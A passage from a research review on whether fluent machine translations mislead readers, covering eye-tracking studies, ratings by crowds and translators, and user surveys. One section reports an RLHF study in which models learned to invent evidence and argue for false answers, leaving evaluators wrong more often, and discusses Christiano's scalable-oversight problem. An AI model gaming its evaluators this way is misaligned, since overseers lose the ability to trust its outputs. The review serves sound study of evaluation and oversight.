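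Both kinds tend to rise with effort, because people generally keep looking at a word while they are working it out. Long, rare and unexpected words all take more time. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *EMTeC*, define as the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context. For the word in position $t$ of a translation, using only the words before it as context, this is

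$$\text{surprisal}(y_t) = -\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a surprisal of about 10. Unlike the formula for how a neural system translates, this one omits the source text $x$, because the reader hasn't seen it.

Neural systems tend to produce words that are likely to follow the preceding ones, so even their mistakes can have low surprisal. An English reader would stop at "police einkesselte him", but "police stabbed him" is probably no harder to read than the correct "police surrounded him".

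Readers may linger on a phrase because they enjoy it, not only because it is difficult. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas (2025), in *To MT or not to MT*, cite research in which people looked longer at the more literary parts of a text, and other research that linked longer fixations to better comprehension.

### Errors that slow readers down

In *Eye Tracking as a Tool for Machine Translation Error Analysis* (Stymne, Danielsson and colleagues, 2012), 33 university students each read four texts translated from English into Swedish, one by a human and one by each of three statistical systems. Two of the researchers checked the machine translations against the English and marked the errors. The team also marked some correct words in each sentence for comparison. The eye-tracking analysis included only 22 students because the other recordings were incomplete.

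These students spent an average of 1,418 milliseconds on an error and 998 on a correct passage. They also fixated on errors more often (3.3 times against 2.5), although the printed test statistic is too small for this difference to be significant and may be a misprint. Over whole texts, eye movements didn't differ significantly between the human and machine translations.

The students looked longest at word-order errors, then at incorrect and missing words. They spent the least time on untranslated English words, but they all had a good command of English. Word order mainly affects fluency, but the incorrect-word category included both bad grammar and wrong word choices, so the results can't show whether students paused over a wrong word that fitted the sentence. Stymne and colleagues say that tracking the eyes of people who read only the translation can measure fluency but not adequacy.

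Similar studies don't separate the two kinds of error either. Colman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kasperavičienė and colleagues (2020) in which people read news articles machine-translated into Lithuanian. Readers looked longer and more often at errors than at correct passages, and they spent the most time on lexical errors, which can be either obvious nonsense or sensible words with the wrong meaning. When Tomczak-Łukaszewska compared good and poor human translations from English into Polish, readers put more effort into the poor ones, particularly sentences on which the translator had spent little time. But the study's quality scores combined language errors with accuracy errors.

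Eye movements can also fail to reflect differences in quality that readers notice. *Eye tracking measures as indicators of readability for machine-translated texts* (2014) compared uncorrected, partly corrected and fully corrected machine translations from English into Slovene. Readers gave the three kinds different ratings, but their eye movements differed only between the uncorrected and fully corrected texts.

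Colman and colleagues also summarise two studies of people using translated software. Doherty and O'Brien (2014) tested support instructions for an online file storage system. People took longer to complete tasks and made more and longer fixations with machine-translated Japanese instructions than with the original English ones. The Spanish, French and German machine translations were as usable as the English. Guerberof Arenas, Moorkens and O'Brien (2021) gave people tasks in Microsoft Word. Fixations were longer on average with German, Japanese or Spanish menus than with English ones, but it made no difference whether a human or a machine had translated the menus.

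Both studies compared whole versions of a text or interface rather than different kinds of error. Software users, unlike most readers, can also test what a translation tells them. If a fluent instruction names the wrong button, they may find out by pressing it.

### Reading a whole novel

Colman and colleagues recorded 20 Dutch-speaking students of applied language studies as they read Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. The students read a quarter of the novel in each of four sessions, alternating between a human translation and one that Google Translate's neural system had produced in May 2019. Half started with the human translation.

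These were the average reading times:

| | Human translation | Google Translate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on a word | 215 ms | 218 ms | 1.5% |
| All fixations on a word | 234 ms | 240 ms | 2.7% |
| From first reaching a word to moving past it, including any rereading | 275 ms | 294 ms | 6.7% |
| A whole paragraph | 20.8 s | 21.7 s | 4.5% |

The differences are small, considering that 66 per cent of the machine-translated sentences contained at least one error. Colman and colleagues didn't test them for significance, because simple averages don't account for other influences such as word length. The largest increase is in the measure that includes rereading earlier words. This suggests that students recognised the individual words fairly easily but sometimes had trouble making sense of them together.

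An annotator had already classified 41 per cent of the errors as accuracy errors and 59 per cent as fluency errors. Colman and colleagues say that in principle only fluency errors can affect eye movements, but that losing the meaning often makes the text odd as well. Google turned "a good yarn about old times" into something like "a good ball of wool about old times". This mistranslation counted as a fluency error because it made the sentence illogical. "Come and be refreshed!" became "Come and be renewed!", which counted as an accuracy error. About half of the fluency errors were coherence problems, like the ball of wool, so the labels don't fully separate bad wording from wrong meaning.

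The 2022 paper doesn't compare eye movements on the two kinds of error, but the recordings are public, so researchers could compare mistranslations that fit their context with correct words of similar length and frequency. If readers spent no longer on the mistranslations, that would be good evidence that fluent errors have little effect on reading. Researchers would have to allow for how well each student knew English, since someone who knows the word "yarn" may guess what went wrong.

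The students also answered multiple-choice questions about the plot. They got 86 per cent right after reading the human translation and 82 per cent after the machine translation, which wasn't a significant difference. They then read chapter summaries and estimated how closely these matched what they had read. Their estimates averaged 87 per cent for the human translation and 81 per cent for the machine translation, a significant difference. Visible errors seem to have made students doubt their understanding even when they had followed the plot. A fluent mistranslation would have nearly the opposite effect, leaving readers sure of something false.

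### When readers give up

Obvious errors don't always slow readers down. In a pilot study by Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas, eight native Dutch speakers read a science-fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut. Two read the English original, two a human translation, two a corrected machine translation, and two the raw output of a neural system trained on literary texts. Reviewers had marked 528 errors in the raw machine translation and 75 in the human translation.

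Across the translations, readers spent an average of 239 milliseconds per word on segments with errors and 237 on segments without them. Errors had no significant effect in the statistical model either (p = 0.87). The eye-tracking data alone might suggest that readers didn't notice the errors.

In the interviews, however, both people who read the raw machine translation said that many phrases made no sense. They laughed at some, tried to work out what the words should have been, and eventually began to skim. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas suggest that skimming cancelled out the extra time that errors would normally take. So when readers don't slow down at an error, they may have accepted it, or they may have stopped trying to understand the text.

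Readers of the human translation described being absorbed in the story and spent more time per word than readers of the raw machine translation (297 milliseconds against 219). With only two readers for each version, the difference in time could be due to individual reading speed. The two who read the machine translation averaged 9.5 out of 10 on the comprehension questions, compared with 8.5 for the human translation. The analysis recorded whether a segment contained an error but not whether the error affected fluency or adequacy.

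### Little eye-tracking of language-model translations

Researchers have done little eye-tracking research on translations by large language models. In their 2026 survey, Jakobi and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2016 as examples of using eye movements to evaluate machine translation. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas planned to include language models in their next experiment, with more participants and shorter passages.

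Bolliger and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading stories, poems, news articles and other texts written by three language models. These texts were not translations, so the recordings can't show how readers respond when a fluent text misrepresents a source.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, compared 496 articles by human writers with versions that a language model had rewritten. They used a program trained on earlier eye-tracking recordings to predict how long people would spend on each word, and did not track any readers themselves. The rewritten articles were shorter and had slightly lower predicted reading times overall, but higher predicted times per word. Their words were more predictable in context but also longer and rarer. Polished writing by a language model may therefore not be easier to read word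 for word, which makes it harder to explain trust in it by processing fluency.

The program predicts reading time from the text alone, so it would predict the same time for a translated sentence whether or not the translation was accurate.

### Clear sentences with the wrong meaning

*Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020) directly tested whether translations with serious errors can still be easy to understand. Online systems from Google, Bing and Amazon translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian and Serbian. Native speakers of these languages, all researchers or students in computational linguistics, first read only the translations and marked anything they found hard to understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked anything with the wrong meaning. They classed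 each problem as major or minor.

Comprehensibility isn't quite the same as fluency. Popović gives the example "All these experiment was carry out this year", which is ungrammatical but perfectly clear. Still, the order of the task made it possible to see how readers had judged each mistranslation before they knew it was wrong. The annotators marked 1,963 words as having major adequacy problems:

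| How understandable the mistranslated words had seemed | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem marked | 588 | 30% |
| Minor problem | 490 | 25% |
| Major problem | 885 | 45% |

About 70 per cent of omissions were also in passages that had seemed understandable. These figures support the premise behind the eye-tracking prediction, that many adequacy errors give readers no difficulty.

Of the roughly 15,300 words that nobody had marked as hard to understand, 588, or about 4 per cent, had a seriously wrong meaning. Of the 1,887 words with major comprehension problems, 885, or 47 per cent, did. So a reader would have been sensible to trust the clear passages more than the confusing ones. But a reader who accepted everything clear and rejected everything confusing would have missed 30 per cent of the seriously wrong words and thrown away 1,002 words whose meaning was right or nearly right.

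Popović says that readers who find a mistranslation fully comprehensible accept the incorrect information. But the annotators marked only what they couldn't understand, and a person can understand a claim without believing it. The annotators were also looking for problems, and they knew English well enough to guess the original wording behind some odd phrases. Without that knowledge, ordinary readers might find more of the text confusing, but they might also overlook problems that a careful annotator would mark.

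### Marking answers against the source

A comprehension test can reveal a misreading only if the answer key follows the source. In the museum experiment, "I saw a story come to life" became "I saw history come to life". Suppose a test asks what the writer saw, and a reader of the translation answers "history". That answer is wrong if the key follows the Spanish, but if the key follows the translation, it is right and shows only that the reader understood the English. If the reader is wrong but confident, the translation has probably misled them. A blank or a hesitant guess would suggest that it had confused them.

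Some readers make mistakes even with good translations, so researchers need a comparison group that reads a human translation. Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, had 30 people answer open questions about German texts that they read only in English. Teachers of German as a foreign language normally use such questions to test students' comprehension of the German. Readers earned 81 per cent of the marks with professional translations. With commercial machine translations they earned 75 per cent (Google), 71 per cent (Bing) and 68 per cent (Systran), and with a basic statistical system that the researchers had built they earned 59 per cent. The machine translations dated from 2015, before Google moved to neural translation.

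Forcada and colleagues also tried a cheaper test. They removed words from a sentence in the professional translation and asked people to fill the gaps, using the machine translation as a hint. Filling the gap in "In 2011, ____ was the president of the Green Party", for example, amounts to answering "Who was the president of the Green Party in 2011?" Since the missing words come from the professional translation, a reader who copies a mistranslation gets no credit.

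A reader might fill some gaps by common sense alone, so the researchers chose words that were hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. They measured this by entropy, which is the average surprisal of all the words that could fill the gap:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w \mid \text{rest})\,\log_2 p(w \mid \text{rest})$$

Here $w$ is a possible word and "rest" is the remainder of the sentence. Entropy is zero if only one word is possible and high if many words are about equally likely.

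Sixty people took this test. They filled 19 per cent of the hard gaps correctly without a hint and 58 per cent with a machine translation. When the researchers also accepted synonyms, the figures rose to 31 and 76 per cent. Even these older systems clearly conveyed much of the meaning. But a wrong word scored the same as a blank, so the results don't distinguish people the translation misled from those it puzzled. Examining the wrong answers would help, because if several people wrote the same wrong word and it was in the machine translation, they had probably believed the translation.

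In *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Javorský, Macháček and Bojar, 2022), fourteen Czech speakers whose German ranged from none to intermediate watched or listened to German recordings with live Czech subtitles from a neural system. A teacher of German wrote the comprehension questions and answer key from the German originals, without regard to the translation. The questions were factual and open-ended to prevent guessing, and participants could say that they had known an answer but forgotten it.

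Participants answered about a third of the questions correctly after watching live. With unlimited time to study the translation, one person answered 59 per cent correctly on average. The score rose to 81 per cent when an answer counted as correct if either of two people got it right. So the translation contained much of what a single reader missed, and Javorský and colleagues attributed the gap to inattention. Wrong answers are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers check each one against the translation. The 81 per cent may be too high, because the researchers had excluded some recordings that the system translated badly.

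Of these tests, only the Swedish one reported how sure readers were of their answers. After each text, Stymne and colleagues asked three multiple-choice questions and had the students rate their confidence. The students also rated the fluency of each text on an eight-point scale:

| Translation | Correct answers | Average confidence when correct | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 64.5% | 7.19 | 5.56 |
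| Statistical, large training set | 67.3% | 6.82 | 4.16 |
| Statistical, large training set with special handling of compound words | 59.5% | 6.43 | 3.50 |
| Statistical, small training set | 59.3% | 5.97 | 3.33 |

The translations rank in the same order by reader confidence as by fluency, but in a different order by share of correct answers. This would be expected if readers based their confidence on how well a text read. But there were only about 100 answers for each translation, and none of the differences were significant. The paper also gives confidence only for correct answers, while testing whether a translation misleads readers requires measuring their confidence in wrong answers.

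The museum experiment comes closer, because the correct picture matched the Spanish and visitors rated their confidence in wrong choices as well as right ones. But the finding that harmful mistranslations barely affected confidence comes from averages across all choices, right and wrong, so it doesn't show how sure visitors were when they chose wrongly.

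## Ratings by crowds, translators and novel readers, and what systems learn from them

If people rely on fluency only because they can't check a translation, then people who can check it should pay little attention to fluency. Translation competitions can test this, because their raters usually see the source or a professional translation beside the machine's version. Developers also use ratings to choose between systems and sometimes to train them, which does little to reduce the kinds of error that raters tend to miss.

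### Why fluency and adequacy scores rose together

In 2007, when WMT was still a workshop, more than 100 people scored its entries from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy. Most of them were competitors or volunteers, and they could see both the source and a human translation. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that the two sets of scores put the systems in nearly the same order. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation:

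$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems and $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks. Five systems translated German news commentary into English, and the only disagreement was that the systems in second and third place changed places. That gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Across 12 such comparisons, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 1. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought that people had trouble telling the two qualities apart and that "the distinction might be false". *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers took this finding as evidence that they didn't need both scores, and some merged them into a single scale.

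The scores for fluency and meaning may have risen together because smooth wording influenced how raters judged meaning, or because good systems were better at both. The 2007 correlations can't distinguish these explanations because they compare whole systems. A system that gets both grammar and meaning badly wrong will come last on both scales even if the raters judge every sentence perfectly.

The conditions certainly left room for general impressions. Raters spent an average of 26 seconds on a sentence, including both scores, and had no instructions on how to quantify lost meaning. Two raters gave a sentence the same adequacy score only 38 per cent of the time, when chance alone would produce 20 per cent. The usual correction for chance, called kappa, is

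$$\kappa = \frac{0.38-0.20}{1-0.20} \approx 0.23$$

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters who saw the same sentence twice gave it the same adequacy score only 57 per cent of the time.

An experiment outside translation shows how one fault can affect the scores for others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark errors in texts by language models. To check that the workers were paying attention, the researchers included some responses that belonged to a different request. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than others to get facts wrong or contradict themselves. The workers still marked them down for both. They had probably decided the responses were bad and then found more faults in them. Clumsy wording could well have the same effect on adequacy scores, though the experiment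 didn't test this.

However, Lim and colleagues found a trade-off between fluency and accuracy among rival translations of the same passage. The more fluent versions usually scored lower on accuracy, but they should have scored higher if raters couldn't separate the two. These ratings came from annotators who marked and categorized individual errors, which makes it harder for an overall impression to affect both scores.

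Ratings of this kind also suggest that the link between adequacy and fluency depends on how good the systems are. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) reports that the two rise together among weaker systems, but that among the best systems, the more adequate ones tend to be less fluent. The systems of 2007 were weak by today's standards, so much of the early correlation was probably real, though raters could have exaggerated it without anyone noticing.

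Graham and colleagues collected adequacy and fluency scores in separate sessions to keep one judgment from influencing the other. Crowd workers scored adequacy by comparing the translation with a human one, and scored fluency seeing only the translation. To identify unreliable workers, Graham and colleagues included damaged copies of some translations, with a phrase deleted for the adequacy task or a pair of words repeated for the fluency task. Workers passed if the damage lowered their scores by clearly more than their scores varied when they saw the same translation twice.

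For translations from Spanish into English, workers who passed had done 53 per cent of the fluency batches but only 35 per cent of the adequacy batches. This might mean missing content is harder to notice than odd repetition, even with the full version in view. But some workers were clicking at random to earn money quickly, and the pattern reversed for translations into Spanish (63 per cent for fluency and 73 per cent for adequacy).

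### Crowd workers and professionals

In 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that bilingual crowd workers scored it about as highly as human translators. *Attaining the Unattainable* (2018) points out that the team gave no details of these raters' language skills or how far they agreed with each other, and describes a new evaluation by professional translators and by bilingual people without translation qualifications. Läubli and colleagues also re-examined the claim that year and argued for judging whole documents. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice inconsistencies between sentences.

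According to Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, both re-examinations found that professional translators could tell human translations from machine ones. Freitag and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison of ten sets of translations, some by humans, for each of two language pairs from WMT's 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professionals scored the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, and both could see the source and the rest of the document. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment, with a penalty of five points for most major errors and one for most minor ones.

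These are the rankings for translations from Chinese into English. The competition's own raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one and didn't need to know Chinese:

| | Competition raters | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
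| WeChat AI | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5= | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5= | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two groups of professionals agreed almost perfectly, although they used different methods and shared no members. The crowd workers disagreed with the professionals who used the same scale, so the difference must come mainly from the raters. A professional human translation came last in the competition's ranking, behind eight machine translation systems.

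When rating translations from English into German, the crowd workers went wrong by scoring the weakest machine translation far too leniently. They gave it 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32. The two groups rated the best human translation similarly, with 5.31 from the crowd workers and 5.16 from the professionals.

Accuracy errors accounted for most of the gap between the machine and human translations. In the same language pair, the machine translations received 3.3 times as many penalty points as the human ones for accuracy errors and 2.1 times as many for fluency errors. About 24 per cent of the accuracy errors were major, compared with less than 2 per cent of the fluency errors. Crowd workers who saw little difference between the human and machine translations had probably missed many accuracy errors, or hadn't thought them important, even though they could see the source.

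They may not have been rewarding polish, however. One of the German translations came from linguists who had reworded an existing human translation as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine, but the competition's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. The evidence fits this conclusion imperfectly, because the competition's raters for German were researchers and translators. The crowd workers placed the reworded version fifth, behind two machines. Still, raters who can consult the source may favour wording that is easy to match with it, even though this is often not the most natural wording. Monolingual readers can't make that comparison, so they could favour natural wording instead.

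Professional translators also care about polish when they translate. In the Chinese–English data, the human translations received more penalty points than the machine ones for omissions (0.65 per segment against 0.51) and additions (0.11 against 0.03). Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read better.

Correcting a translation is harder than scoring it, because the editor has to find each error and fix it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a 2017 comparison by Castilho and colleagues that covered 11 languages. Crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did for both fluency and adequacy, and made very few corrections. Castilho and colleagues suggest that people without training overlook subtle problems and tend to accept a translation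 that would be hard to improve. The crowd workers may therefore have noticed some of the errors they left uncorrected.

### Thirty pages of a novel, twice

The readers in the 2026 study by Ferstler and colleagues had no source text to consult, but they spent far longer with the translations than most raters do. The researchers chose 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese and took about 8,000 words from the start of each published English translation. For comparison, they set up two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, to translate the same pages, review the results for faithfulness and style, and revise them.

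Fifteen avid readers each read both versions of two books. Every book had two readers, one who started with the human version and one who started with the AI version. At least a day later, the readers compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and bad phrases, and explained which version they preferred.

| | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
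| Preferred after reading both excerpts | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred in side-by-side passages | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
| Readers fairly or very willing to read on | 66% | 54% |
| Words highlighted as good, per 1,000 | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Words highlighted as poor, per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 |

Readers' preference for the human version was statistically significant for the passages but not for the whole excerpts, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for its share runs from 44 to 80 per cent. Readers also rated the human versions significantly higher for smoothness and acceptability as published translations. Preferences varied widely between books, with the AI version winning 4 per cent of the passages in one and 88 per cent in another. The two readers of each book preferred the same version of the excerpt for only six of the 15 books.

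The readers' preference for the human translations is consistent with the idea that polish wins people over, because they found those versions more polished. Of the 19 who preferred the human excerpt, 15 mentioned how smoothly it read and eight said it was easier to follow. The most common complaint about the AI versions was sentence structure, which came up in 15 of 30 comments.

Nobody asked the readers about accuracy, and they couldn't have judged it. In the AI version of a novel by the Polish writer Wiesław Myśliwski, a man's "legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". In the human version, "your legs won't do what they're told to". One reader found the human version much more natural, as most people would. It may also be the better translation, but a reader would need Polish to know whether the strange phrasing came from the machine or from Myśliwski. Another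 reader preferred "violin" in the AI version of a different Polish novel to "fiddle" in the human one because it made more sense in context, so that reader was judging plausibility rather than accuracy.

The same limits apply to readers' guesses about which version was the machine's. These guesses were little better than chance, even when readers felt sure. Of the 20 guesses that readers were very or extremely confident about, eight were wrong. Some readers took dashes as a sign of AI, and some thought a machine would avoid swearing. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the AI's.

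A small extension of the study suggests that detection is easier when the machine writes less fluently. Five readers compared human and AI translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five correctly identified the AI version. The Polish AI translation used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles" where the human translator used the ordinary word for an obituary. Readers of English translations get fewer such clues, even when the translations are no more accurate, because the models write better English.

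### When ratings become training

Many developers train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score a model's responses, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and further training adjusts the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. If people favor responses that read well, the first model should learn to write more fluently.

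This can happen even if the raters care much more about accuracy. Suppose a rater deducts $w$ points for each error of a given kind but notices only a proportion $q$ of them. On average, an error of that kind costs the system

$$\text{expected penalty} = q \times w$$

In an invented example, a rater deducts five points for a mistranslation and one for a clumsy phrase, but notices 10 per cent of mistranslations and 90 per cent of clumsy phrases. The system then loses an average of 0.5 points per mistranslation and 0.9 per clumsy phrase. Training on these ratings would discourage clumsy phrases almost twice as strongly as mistranslations, although the rater considers a mistranslation five times as serious.

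Hosking and colleagues found something similar in ratings of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models available in 2023, and another group scored their overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the request, such as the article to be summarised, lowered it much less.

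In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers marked errors in a subset of the texts and compared the results with the crowd workers' marks. The crowd workers missed factual errors and misrepresentations in general, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts had fewer factual errors than texts written without special instructions. Hosking and colleagues suggest that this was because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowd workers nevertheless marked more factual errors in the cautious texts. Complicated language didn't significantly change how many factual errors they marked.

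The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their marks aren't an entirely neutral standard. Assertiveness is also different from fluency, and fewer than 1 per cent of the texts in the first experiment had grammar or spelling errors, so the study couldn't measure the effect of clumsy wording. It does show that tone can keep people from noticing that a summary is unfaithful, even when they can check it against the original article in their own language.

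Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, so training on such scores would reward models for sounding sure of themselves. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. This only hints that human feedback makes models more assertive, because it is a single model and the models differed in many other ways.

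*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the training by comparing the same models before and after it. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

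Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once on judgments of similar arguments and once on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests like those the students tended to write.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
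|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the top row, the evaluators ended up wrong on more than half of their two-way choices. They were also more often confident when they approved a wrong answer.

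More than polished wording misled the evaluators. The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read, yet passed more of the tests that evaluators wrote. Training favoured whatever passed the evaluators' check. Smooth wording helps an output pass only when the check depends on wording, as it largely does when a monolingual reader judges a translation.

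Both studies used models that are now old, and those Wen and colleagues trained were small, at about seven billion parameters. A model that can't improve much at a hard task can raise its score mainly by seeming better, whereas a more capable model could also raise it by being right. The evaluators were also short of time. The size of the effect may be quite different with current models and more careful raters, but the incentive to seem right exists wherever approval is easier to get than correctness.

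Besides ratings by monolingual readers, developers rely on automatic measures of quality. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) finds that most of the popular measures favour adequacy over fluency. The WMT tests that researchers use to compare measures have the same bias because of the translations they contain. A team that optimises its system for such a measure might make it more literal than readers would like. In the study of novels, every automatic measure scored the AI versions higher, but readers preferred the human ones. Whether a system comes to favour fluency therefore depends on which ratings or measures its developers use.

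### What a bilingual person can settle

Fluent summaries and answers can mislead people in much the same way as fluent translations, but readers can check them more easily. Someone who doubts a summary can read the article, and someone who doubts an answer about a long passage can look for the relevant part. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues might have done much better with an hour instead of three minutes. A monolingual reader who doubts a translation gains little from spending more time with the source.

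Researchers and developers can check translations more easily than other kinds of output because they can ask someone who knows both languages. A bilingual person can tell within seconds whether the original text describes the German police surrounding a man or stabbing him. They only have to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, not whether either is true. By contrast, the correct answers in the question-answering experiment came from several people working without time limits, and there may be no one who can tell whether a new scientific claim is true.

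Bilingual judgment has limits too. Among the six professionals who marked errors in the Chinese–English translations, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the harshest gave 6.27. They could more easily determine whether a translation was badly wrong than exactly how good it was. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking systems reliably would take 951 segment ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Suitable raters can also be hard to find. Graham and colleagues got so few genuine responses from crowd workers judging translations into Czech that they thought it impossible to evaluate that language with crowd workers alone.

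In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked what would happen if there were no bilingual people. Suppose developers have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language invented for *Star Trek*, but no translations between them. A language model trained on both becomes fluent in each, so it presumably has what it needs to explain a Klingon sentence in English. The problem is how to train it to give its best explanation when nobody can tell a good one from a bad one.

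Human feedback fails immediately if the model offers two English explanations of a Klingon sentence to a person who knows no Klingon, because that person can only choose the one that sounds better. A monolingual reader is in the same position, except that in the Klingon case no one else can correct the choice later.

Christiano also considered debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. It works best when the models can break a disagreement into smaller points that the person can check. Suppose one model argues that the Klingon word "qapla" means a great success and the other that it means a minor one. This disagreement is hard to break down because the evidence is spread thinly over every sentence that contains the word, and the models would have to agree on what the rest of a sentence means before they could interpret it. A model might not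 even be able to list its evidence, just as a Spanish speaker can't recall every sentence that taught them a word.

His tentative idea was to judge explanations by their usefulness. A helper model would assist a person in predicting the next word of Klingon texts, and training would reward the helper when the person's predictions improved. A false account of what "qapla" means should lead to worse predictions, so checking predictions against the texts would reveal errors that the person couldn't see. But the helper could also succeed by passing on its own predictions without explaining anything. The method therefore needs some way of favouring helpers that explain what words mean. Christiano had no detailed proposal for this and called the approach a vague hope.

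Christiano chose translation because he expected the same difficulty to arise with other kinds of knowledge. A model might have good grounds for predicting that a business plan will make money, based on patterns in more data than any person could read, and its overseers would have to accept or reject the prediction without being able to check it. With existing human languages, checking is usually possible but expensive, since someone can read both texts. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues consider a real case closer to Christiano's. They ask whether machine learning could translate the communication of highly intelligent animals, for which no bilingual person exists to check whether a fluent English version is right.

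## Surveys, interviews and incidents outside the laboratory

Most people who use machine translation never have a bilingual person check the result, so researchers know far more about errors in test sentences than about errors in daily life. Savoldi and colleagues point out that studies involving ordinary users are still rare. Most of the evidence comes from user reports, staged conversations, and mistakes that somebody happened to discover.

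### Satisfied users

In July 2019, 1,200 UK residents, selected to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, answered an online survey about machine translation. Of the 911 who said they had used it, 93 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied and 68 per cent rated it as accurate. Most used it for leisure, and the most common task was reading something online. Only 2 per cent had used it in a serious situation, such as at a hospital or police station, and 77 per cent saw no risk in using it.

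For most of them this was probably a sensible view. One person used it to be "nosy" about what Facebook friends had posted, and a mistake there costs nothing. But people can only be dissatisfied with errors they notice. If a system gets a share $e$ of its translations wrong, and users notice a share $q$ of the errors, then

$$\text{share of translations that seem fine} = 1 - eq$$

A satisfaction survey counts undetected errors as successes. If, to use invented figures, 10 per cent of translations were wrong and readers noticed a fifth of those, 98 per cent of all translations would seem fine to them.

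Users may also mean different things by "accurate". The survey asked people to describe their ideal automatic translator, and many of those who wanted accuracy described it in terms of grammar. One hoped for a translator that was "completely grammatically accurate". Someone who thinks of accuracy this way might call a system accurate because its English is good, so the 68 per cent may partly reflect fluency. This evidence is indirect, since the question was about future systems.

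A few people had used machine translation for serious matters and still saw no risk. One, a border officer, valued its speed. Another, a nurse, had used Google Translate to explain medication to a Polish patient and ask about her pain. The nurse said the app had conveyed the information accurately, but no one else on the ward spoke Polish.

Public service workers were about as satisfied. Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, gives preliminary results from the British survey of 2,520 professionals, 829 of whom described using machine translation at work. These were their opinions of it:

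| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It worked well for my purposes | 81% | 4% |
| I would choose to use it again | 82% | 3% |
| It was confusing | 10% | 70% |
| It involved more risks than benefits | 11% | 62% |

About 89 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could overcome language barriers with machine translation, although 72 per cent said that their workplace training had never mentioned it. More than three-quarters had used it in frontline work or for information meant for the public.

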